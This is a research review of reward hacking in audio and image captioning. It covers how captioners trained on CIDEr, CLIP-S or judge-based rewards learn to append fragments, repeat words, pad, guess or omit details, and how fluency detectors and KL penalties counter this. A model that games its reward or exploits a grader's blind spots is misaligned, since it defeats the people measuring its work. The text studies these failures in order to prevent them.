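Audio captioning means describing a sound recording in a sentence. The field took its metrics, including SPIDEr, from image captioning, and some groups also adopted CIDEr training. Audio papers do not multiply scores by 100, so a CIDEr of 0.41 corresponds to 41 on the scale used for COCO.

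*Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily these metrics can be misled. In one example, the reference caption describes crackling paper with a woman speaking in the background. The half-wrong caption "Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking" had a CIDEr of 0.41, and adding "and in the" raised it to 0.64. SPICE stayed at 0.44, so SPIDEr, the average of the two, would rise from about 0.43 to 0.54. A fair paraphrase, "Young woman speaking with crinkling noise", had a CIDEr of 0.11 and a SPICE of zero. SPICE thus does not protect against this kind of fragment, contrary to what Li and colleagues had expected.

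Zhou and colleagues collected human judgments on 3,421 pairs of captions from two audio datasets, AudioCaps and Clotho. When both captions were machine-generated, CIDEr matched the human judgment in 61.2% of AudioCaps pairs and 56.0% of Clotho pairs. SPICE matched it in just under half of the pairs in each dataset, which is no better than guessing.

One of the captioners, trained with reinforcement learning in addition to ordinary training, had come second in a 2021 competition judged by CIDEr and SPICE. On Clotho, people ranked it last of four systems, below the same architecture without reinforcement learning. The system they ranked first copied the caption of the most similar training recording. Direct human comparisons of captioners with and without reinforcement learning are rare in this literature, and in this one the extra training seems to have made captions worse.

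Zhou and colleagues proposed a replacement metric, FENSE. It uses Sentence-BERT, a network that maps sentences with similar meanings to similar lists of numbers, to measure how similar a caption is to the reference captions. A second network estimates the probability that the caption contains a fluency error. If the probability exceeds 0.9, FENSE divides the score by ten.

FENSE's error detector was trained using human captions damaged on purpose, for example by adding "and a" at the end, deleting a verb or repeating an event. In a test on 723 machine captions, 96.8% of the captions it flagged had errors, and it found 76.4% of the captions with errors. FENSE agreed with human judgments on 84.6% of the pairs of machine captions from AudioCaps and 72.8% of those from Clotho. Without the detector, the figures were 73.6% and 66.9%.

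### SPIDEr-FL and the DCASE rankings

DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) runs an annual competition for systems that analyze sound. DCASE's *Automated Audio Captioning* (2023) ranked entries by SPIDEr-FL, which uses the same detector to find captions with fluency errors and divides their SPIDEr scores by ten. Zhou and colleagues had warned that metrics without such a penalty could be "easily gamed by systems exploiting the weakness".

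*Improving Automated Audio Captioning Fluency Through Data Augmentation and Ensemble Selection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the same captioner with and without CIDEr training. The three versions differ in learning rate and in whether training replaced some nouns with synonyms.

| Version | SPIDEr: supervised | SPIDEr: CIDEr-trained | SPIDEr-FL: supervised | SPIDEr-FL: CIDEr-trained |
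|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 0.291 | 0.320 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Lower learning rate | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.295 | 0.227 |
| Lower rate, with synonyms | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.306 | 0.226 |

CIDEr training raised SPIDEr by about 0.03 each time and lowered SPIDEr-FL by 0.07 to 0.14. If flagged captions had average scores before the penalty, the size of the drop implies that the detector flagged roughly 35% to 58% of captions after CIDEr training, compared with less than 2% before it. One caption read "a fishing line is being wound up and a keys in".

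In the DCASE (2023) results, the three systems with the highest SPIDEr were all CIDEr-trained entries from this team, and were the only ones that listed reinforcement learning. Under SPIDEr-FL they ranked 4th, 26th and 27th of 29. The winner used only supervised training, and its score of 0.327 was the same with and without the penalty.

The team's single captioner had a SPIDEr score of 0.312 after supervised training and 0.330 after CIDEr training. Its Sentence-BERT similarity to the references fell from 0.527 to 0.522. By that second measure, the captions were no closer in meaning to the references, though the fragments may have lowered the similarity a little.

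The entry that came 4th was an ensemble of supervised and CIDEr-trained captioners. In their later experiments, Kim and colleagues got the best results by combining four supervised captioners with one trained on CIDEr. This ensemble scored 0.341 on SPIDEr and 0.332 on SPIDEr-FL, compared with 0.308 and 0.305 for the four supervised captioners alone. The CIDEr-trained captioner had therefore learned something useful as well as its bad endings, and the other four probably outweighed it when it would have stopped mid-phrase. However, the ensemble has to run five networks for every caption. *Improving Audio Caption Fluency with Automatic Error Correction* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) leaves the captioner unchanged and corrects its sentences afterwards.

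The ranking appears to have moved to FENSE by 2024. The top system in the DCASE (2024) results scored 0.554 on FENSE but only 0.241 on SPIDEr-FL, a score that would have placed it 26th the year before on the same recordings. *Expanding on EnCLAP with Auxiliary Retrieval Model for Automated Audio Captioning* (2024), which describes another entry, also reports its result as a FENSE score. *AVI-Bench* (2026), which tests models that process both sound and video, still uses FENSE for captions, with a penalty that grows smoothly with the detector's estimate.

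The 2024 winner scored only 0.018 higher on FENSE than the 2023 winner, while its CIDEr was 0.344, compared with 0.505 for the 2023 winner. Entrants' systems may have produced better captions that shared fewer phrases with the references, or entrants may have begun fitting their systems to the new metric. If FENSE were used as a training reward, reinforcement learning could favour the kinds of error its detector does not recognize, because the detector misses about one error in four and was trained on a fixed list of deliberate mistakes.

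### The cause of the bad endings

The audio captioners used different data and a different kind of input, but CIDEr training still made them break off mid-phrase about as often as the captioners trained on COCO. The cause therefore cannot be peculiar to COCO's captions or to networks that process images. The supervised versions of the same audio captioners made almost no such errors, which suggests that the second stage of training, CIDEr optimization, causes them.

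The audio experiments do not separate the effects of the CIDEr formula from those of its implementation. Kim and colleagues do not mention whether their reward counted the end token, and omitting it would be enough to produce these endings. But a missing end token cannot explain the repetition of "casas", or the endless captions of Liu and colleagues, which came from a reward that has no n-grams. The form of the fault changed with the reward and the length of the references, and in each case it matched something the formula rewarded or failed to penalize.

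## Rewarding agreement with the image

Rewards based on reference captions discourage true details that none of the reference writers mentioned. Checking the caption against the image avoids this problem. Researchers first used such a check alongside the CIDEr reward, and some later stopped using reference captions.

### A retrieval test added to CIDEr

Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, kept the CIDEr reward and subtracted a penalty for captions that could belong to another image. The penalty comes from a retrieval model, which turns images and captions into vectors and measures the similarity $s(I,c)$ of a pair by the cosine between them. They trained this model on human captions and then froze it. During the captioner's training, it compares each sampled caption $c$ with the other images $I'$ and captions $c'$ in a batch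 of 128:

$$L(c,I) = \max_{c'}\big[0.2 + s(I,c') - s(I,c)\big]_+ + \max_{I'}\big[0.2 + s(I',c) - s(I,c)\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. The penalty is zero if the caption and its image are more similar to each other, by at least 0.2, than either is to anything else in the batch. The full reward is

$$r(c) = \mathrm{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda L(c,I).$$

Suppose a caption has a similarity of 0.60 with its own image and 0.55 with the closest other image, and no other caption is nearly as similar to the image. The penalty is 0.15. This subtracts a moderate 15 CIDEr points from the reward with $\lambda = 1$, but 150 with $\lambda = 10$, which is more than an ordinary caption's score.

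The table shows how the weight affected an attention-based captioner's results on 5,000 validation images. "Colour" is the part of SPICE that covers colours. For the last column, five workers saw each caption with two similar photographs and chose the one it described. The column gives the share of 300 pairs for which at least four workers chose correctly. Random guessing would give 19%.

| Training | CIDEr | Colour | Distinct captions | Identified by people |
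|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 110.8 | 11.8 | 2,982 | 54.6% |
| CIDEr only | 113.3 | 7.2 | 2,640 | 51.3% |
| CIDEr, $\lambda = 1$ | 114.1 | 9.3 | 3,235 | 53.2% |
| CIDEr, $\lambda = 5$ | 110.3 | 12.0 | 4,089 | 60.9% |
| CIDEr, $\lambda = 10$ | 105.5 | 12.9 | 4,471 | 65.1% |

The penalty restored mentions of colour that CIDEr training had suppressed, and at high weights it made it considerably easier for people to match captions to their images. A small weight even raised CIDEr slightly, with a similar gain on the COCO server, from 109.1 to 110.0. Luo and colleagues presume that the extra term helped training move away from a poor solution. If so, SCST on CIDEr alone had missed captions that would have scored higher on CIDEr, although a gain this small could also be chance.

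At $\lambda = 10$ the captioner began to repeat its most distinctive words. For a photograph of a plane at dusk, it wrote "a plane flying in the sky with a sunset" at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 10$ its caption began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset". Another caption ended "at night at night". The retrieval model reduces each caption to one vector, and repeating a word probably moves that vector closer to images of what the word names. CIDEr-D's clipping gives no credit for the repetition, but at this weight the CIDEr term is too weak to prevent it.

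The retrieval test also doesn't reward the captioner for finishing a sentence. For one bathroom, the captioner trained only on CIDEr produced "a bathroom with a toilet and sink in the", and the one with $\lambda = 10$ produced "a dirty bathroom with a toilet and a dirty". The second caption adds a useful adjective but is also incomplete.

On a separate set of 1,000 pairs, human workers identified the image more often from human captions, while the retrieval model did so more often from captions written with $\lambda = 10$. At least four of five workers identified the image from 82.4% of the human captions and 64.6% of the machine ones. The retrieval model identified it from 74.3% of the human captions and 79.8% of the machine ones. A second retrieval model, with the same design but separate training, gave nearly the same figures, so the captioner had learned to write in a way that suits this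 kind of network, and not just one network's quirks, better than it suits people.

### Comparing similar images

The other images in a random batch are often easy to tell apart from the one being captioned. *Compare and Reweight* (2020) instead retrieves similar images and uses their reference captions. It scores a caption with CIDErBtw, the caption's CIDEr similarity to those references, so a low value means the caption is distinctive. The method gives more weight to the image's own distinctive references in both the cross-entropy loss and the CIDEr reward.

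Weighting the reference captions changes which details raise the reward. By the earlier approximation, adding a word raises the reward when the share of references that use it exceeds half of the caption's current similarity. If one of five writers mentions that a boat is docked, the share is 20%. Doubling the weight of that writer's caption raises the share to two-sixths, or 33%. The reward still measures agreement with human-written captions, so it cannot credit a detail that none of them mentions. *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting* (2022) extends the method with further weighting schemes.

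Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Difference Encoding and Attention*, build the comparison into the captioner, which processes a group of similar images together and gives more attention to objects unlike those in the rest of the group. Additional losses train it to predict distinctive words from the references. They give the example of a traffic light caption that omits the colour, which is little help to a blind person who wants to cross the street. They report more distinctive captions without an excessive loss of accuracy, and their user study supported this. They also warn that putting too much weight on retrieval makes captioners repeat distinctive words, as happened at $\lambda = 10$.

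### CLIP as the reward

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. A caption's CLIP-S score is 2.5 times the cosine between its vector and the image's, or zero if the cosine is negative. The score requires no reference captions. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained a captioner using SCST with CLIP-S as the reward and compared it with versions trained on other rewards.

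| Reward | CIDEr | CLIP-S | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4 |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5 |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8 |

Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score by 14.6 points but did not change CLIP-S, which measures how well a caption matches its image. Training on CLIP-S doubled R@1, the percentage of captions that retrieve the correct image as the top result. Human captions, using one per image, reached an R@1 of only 29.5.

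But the captions were badly malformed. One for a zoo photograph ends "tree area enclosure motion stance ear stance". The caption for a man cycling past a train also ends in "motion stance ear stance", so the phrase cannot be a detail of either picture. It presumably raises the CLIP score for many kinds of image. CLIP learned to match captions with images, not to judge grammar, and no other term in the reward penalized such an ending. The retrieval test did not expose the fault because the retrieval model was also a version of CLIP.

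Adding CIDEr to CLIP-S prevented the collapse but also removed most of the benefit. CIDEr probably dominated the sum, since it varies much more from caption to caption than CLIP-S does.

Cho and colleagues therefore trained CLIP's text network to detect bad grammar. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, and trained a small added network to estimate the probability $g(c)$ that a caption was undamaged. The new reward is $2\,\text{CLIP-S} + g(c)$. It removed the strange endings and brought CIDEr back to 71.0, but lowered R@1 by 6.7 points.

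The remaining errors were ones that the damaged captions had not covered. The new captioner describes the cyclist as "a person walking on a bike" and a single zebra as "standing together". Both phrases are grammatical, so a detector trained on scrambled sentences would probably not reject them.

People nonetheless preferred these captions to those of the CIDEr-trained captioner, by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest ties. They also preferred them to the cross-entropy captioner's, but by a narrower margin of 49.0% to 41.8%. This hints that people may have liked the cross-entropy captions better than the CIDEr-trained ones, though the evidence comes from only 50 images and nobody compared those two captioners directly.

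### Staying close to the starting model

Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, changed the optimizer and kept the reward. Their method, DiCO, takes five captions for an image from beam search and lets the CLIP-based score pick the best one, $c_w$. Training then raises the probability of that caption and lowers the probabilities of the other four, always measured against a frozen copy $p_0$ of the starting model:

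$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(c_w)}{p_0(c_w)} - \beta\sum_{i=1}^{4}\gamma_i\log\frac{p(c_i)}{p_0(c_i)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is 0.2, and the weights $\gamma_i$ add up to one and are larger for captions that score further below the best. The loss starts at 0.693. Doubling the probability of the best caption and halving the probabilities of the others lowers it to 0.564, and the gradient shrinks as the gap between them grows. Moratelli and colleagues derive this loss from the KL-penalized objective described earlier.

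They tried both methods on CLIP-S and on PAC-S, another CLIP-based score. The table gives results for their largest image encoder. "Own reward" is the captioner's result on the score it was trained on. A separate classifier scored the grammar.

| Reward | Method | Own reward | CIDEr | R@1 | Grammatical captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S | SCST | 0.865 | 1.1 | 43.3 | 2.6% |
| CLIP-S | DiCO | 0.837 | 82.6 | 46.5 | 95.4% |
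| PAC-S | SCST | 0.862 | 51.1 | 46.7 | 72.6% |
| PAC-S | DiCO | 0.877 | 89.1 | 50.9 | 94.3% |

When trained with SCST on CLIP-S, the captioner reached the highest CLIP-S score but wrote almost no grammatical captions. Its captions repeated 8.8 words on average, compared with 1.7 under DiCO. PAC-S was harder to exploit, but one caption from SCST training on PAC-S still uses "rusty" six times in a row to describe a pair of scissors. DiCO also scored higher than SCST on PAC-S when both were trained to maximize it.

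These results suggest that neither the reward nor the optimizer alone caused the collapse. The same rewards produced mostly grammatical captions when the captioner had to stay near its starting point, and SCST with CIDEr as the reward brought a similar captioner to a CIDEr score of 143.3 without collapse. CIDEr's four-word matches keep captions at least locally close to human phrasing, and CLIP-S has nothing comparable. DiCO's advantage may also come partly from its stopping rule, which used versions of the scores that include the human references.

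Readers judged the captions less harshly than the grammar classifier's results would suggest. Moratelli and colleagues showed people pairs of captions for 1,000 images and asked which was more correct, including in grammar, and which would be more helpful to someone who could not see the picture. Counting ties as half, people preferred DiCO's caption to that of SCST with PAC-S as the reward in 55.4% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59.4% on correctness. DiCO won 88.8% of the helpfulness comparisons against the captioner that Cho and colleagues had trained on CLIP-S alone. Readers seem to mind a few repeated words less than a nonsensical caption.

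DiCO also works with CIDEr as the reward. It scored 144.2 on CIDEr, compared with 143.3 for SCST, and raised SPICE from 23.2 to 24.4. At least in this experiment, staying close to the starting model did not lower its benchmark scores.

### Answering questions from the caption

Xing and colleagues designed CapRL for the long descriptions that vision-language models now write. It rewards a caption when a text-only language model can use it to answer questions about the image, such as what colour a frisbee is. The questions are multiple-choice, and a filter removes those that the language model could answer from general knowledge without the image. Xing and colleagues extend the method to video in *CapRL++*, using the same kind of reward.

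This reward encourages guessing. Suppose each question has four options, and the language model picks at random when the caption has no relevant information. A caption that omits an object's colour then scores 0.25 on average on a question about that colour. If the captioner names a colour that is right with probability $q$, it scores $q$ on average, so naming the colour raises the expected reward whenever $q$ is above 0.25. The reward does not penalize extra length or wrong details that no question covers.

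The results fit this reasoning. *CCCaption* compares the 3-billion-parameter CapRL model with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model it was trained from. Coverage improved substantially, with the share of questions answered correctly from the captions rising from 45.8% to 51.1% across nine question sets. Correctness fell slightly, from 67.8 to 66.9, on a separate test of whether the captions' statements were true. But *CCCaption* also shows a training run in which correctness dropped markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising, which suggests that the loss can grow if training continues.

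*CCCaption* adds a second reward for correctness. It splits the caption into short statements and has a vision-language model judge how well the image supports each one. The combined reward is

$$r = \alpha\,r_{\text{complete}} + (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{correct}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$. The completeness part still counts answered questions, but the questions come from four different models to cover more of the image. The next table shows what happened when each part served as the only reward. ChartQA consists of charts, and OCRBench tests the reading of text in images.

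| Reward | ChartQA: questions answered | ChartQA: correctness | OCRBench: questions answered | OCRBench: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Training on correctness alone made the OCRBench captions much less informative. A model trained this way can most easily avoid misreading a sign by leaving its text out. The completeness reward alone increased both answers and correctness on charts but slightly reduced both on text. Using both rewards avoided the large losses.

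The combined method raised overall correctness only slightly, from 70.2 to 70.6 across nine datasets. The judge may be part of the reason, since it checks at most five statements per caption. It is also Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model the captioner started from, so it may well mark the captioner's mistakes as correct.

### Checking claims one by one

A simpler design has a strong model score the whole caption out of ten. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tests this design with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The reward rose quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. On the Capability captioning benchmark, the average score fell from 69.5 before reinforcement learning to 65.8 after it, and the object-counting score fell from 44.1 to 31.1. Giving the judge a reference caption reduced the damage but did not prevent it. A judge that detects false statements more readily than omissions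 will reward captions that claim less, so this captioner erred in the opposite direction from CapRL.

The paper's own method has the judge list the differences between the caption and a reference, then check each difference against the image. The judge may find either text wrong, both wrong, or both right. Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_c$ and $E_s$ the weighted errors of the caption and the reference, and $W$ the weight of the most severe kind of error. One version of the reward compares the two texts, and the other looks only at the caption's errors:

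$$r_{\text{relative}} = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{E_c - E_s}{W D}, \qquad r_{\text{own}} = 1 - \frac{E_c}{W D}.$$

With ten differences, a caption error of 4, a reference error of 2 and $W = 1.6$, the relative reward is 0.44. If the captioner adds a true detail that the reference leaves out, and the judge counts this as a reference omission of weight 1, the relative reward rises to 0.47, whereas CIDEr would have lowered the score.

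The weights for mild, moderate and severe errors determine which fault the captions have. The table shows the average number of errors per caption for three settings of these weights, on 160 images with human-written descriptions.

| Severity weights | Invented details | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier penalties for severe errors led to fewer invented details but more omissions. The total number of errors still fell, from 2.67 to 2.24. The relative reward, which uses the middle setting by default, raised the Capability average to 71.5.

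*ClaimDiff-RL* also blocks several ways of gaming the judge. Repetition counts as an error, as does hedging when the image is clear, and captions that overuse phrases such as "possibly" lose part of their reward. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because a full reward would favour short captions that make no definite claims.

The evidence for these improvements depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the training references, judged the captions during training, and counted the errors afterwards. Human experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them. When GPT-5.2 repeated the error counts, its counts correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for invented details but only 0.33 for missing facts. The judges are therefore least reliable at measuring omissions, the fault that scoring whole captions had encouraged.

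### Invention in the middle, filler at the end

In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split detailed human references for 198 images into separate claims and checked six captioners' descriptions against them. Averaged over the six captioners, the share of sentences that contradicted the reference was ten percentage points higher in the middle half of a description than in the first quarter. The share that matched no claim rose from 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last. A typical unmatched sentence praises the calm and pleasant atmosphere.

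The second measure overstates the filler somewhat, because a correct detail missing from the reference also matches no claim. The captions still follow a recognizable pattern, starting with the obvious objects, moving to guesses about finer details, and ending with sentences too vague to be wrong.

The training method, PAGER, has a separate reward term for each fault. The reward rises for every reference claim the caption supports and falls for every one it contradicts, with no penalty for omitting a claim. Fine details in the middle half of the caption add to the reward if the reference supports them. Generic sentences in the last quarter reduce it, as does length beyond a limit that grows with the number of claims. PAGER optimizes the sum of these terms with GRPO and a KL penalty. The table compares PAGER with its starting model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and with a CapRL model. The first two columns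 cover the 198 images, and the others cover IIW-400, a set of images with detailed descriptions.

| Model | Contradicted, last quarter | Unmatched, last quarter | Length in tokens | Facts per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.8% | 41.2% | 257 | 5.46 |
| CapRL | 28.3% | 32.2% | 475 | 3.20 |
| PAGER | 23.5% | 32.9% | 412 | 3.43 |

PAGER also reduced the excess of contradictions in the middle from 9.6 to 3.6 percentage points, while CapRL's was 12.5. In pairwise comparisons on IIW-400, PAGER's descriptions beat CapRL's by 89 to 8, not counting ties. CapRL's descriptions were longer, so a preference for length cannot explain that result.

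However, both trained models had become wordy. Multiplying length by density gives about 14 facts per description for both the starting model and PAGER, although PAGER's descriptions are 60% longer. CapRL's descriptions contain about 15 facts and are 85% longer than the starting model's. On a second dataset, DOCCI, PAGER's descriptions contain about two more facts than the starting model's but are 85% longer. PAGER's length budget therefore limited the padding but did not remove it.

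One variant replaced some of the captioner's filler with false detail, bringing back an earlier fault. Hu, Yang and colleagues used a single weight that grew toward the end of the caption instead of separate terms for the middle and the end. Unmatched sentences in the last quarter fell further, from 32.9% to 30.7%, but contradicted ones rose from 23.5% to 29.1%.

### Whether the problem went away

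Image-based rewards corrected the bias against unusual details but did not end reward hacking. Captioners trained on CLIP-S wrote nonsense that CLIP scored highly. Those rewarded for answers wrote longer captions and invented more details, while those rewarded for avoiding mistakes left details out.

The newer captioners' faults are milder than the collapse under CLIP-S. Better rewards may explain this, but these captioners also start from much stronger language models, and some are penalized for drifting away from them. DiCO's results suggest that this penalty matters a great deal. None of these studies varies the reward, the starting model and the penalty separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

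Some of the newest rewards also use consensus, as CIDEr did. In *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a committee of vision-language models describes each image, and the points they agree on become part of a checklist for grading the captioner. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the claims in a reference caption to decide what is important. It gives details outside the reference only limited credit, even when the video confirms them, because unlimited credit would encourage verbosity. This is a middle position between CIDEr, which gave such details no credit, and CapRL, which did not penalize adding them. The right amount of credit depends on how much detail a reader wants, which cannot be determined from the image alone.
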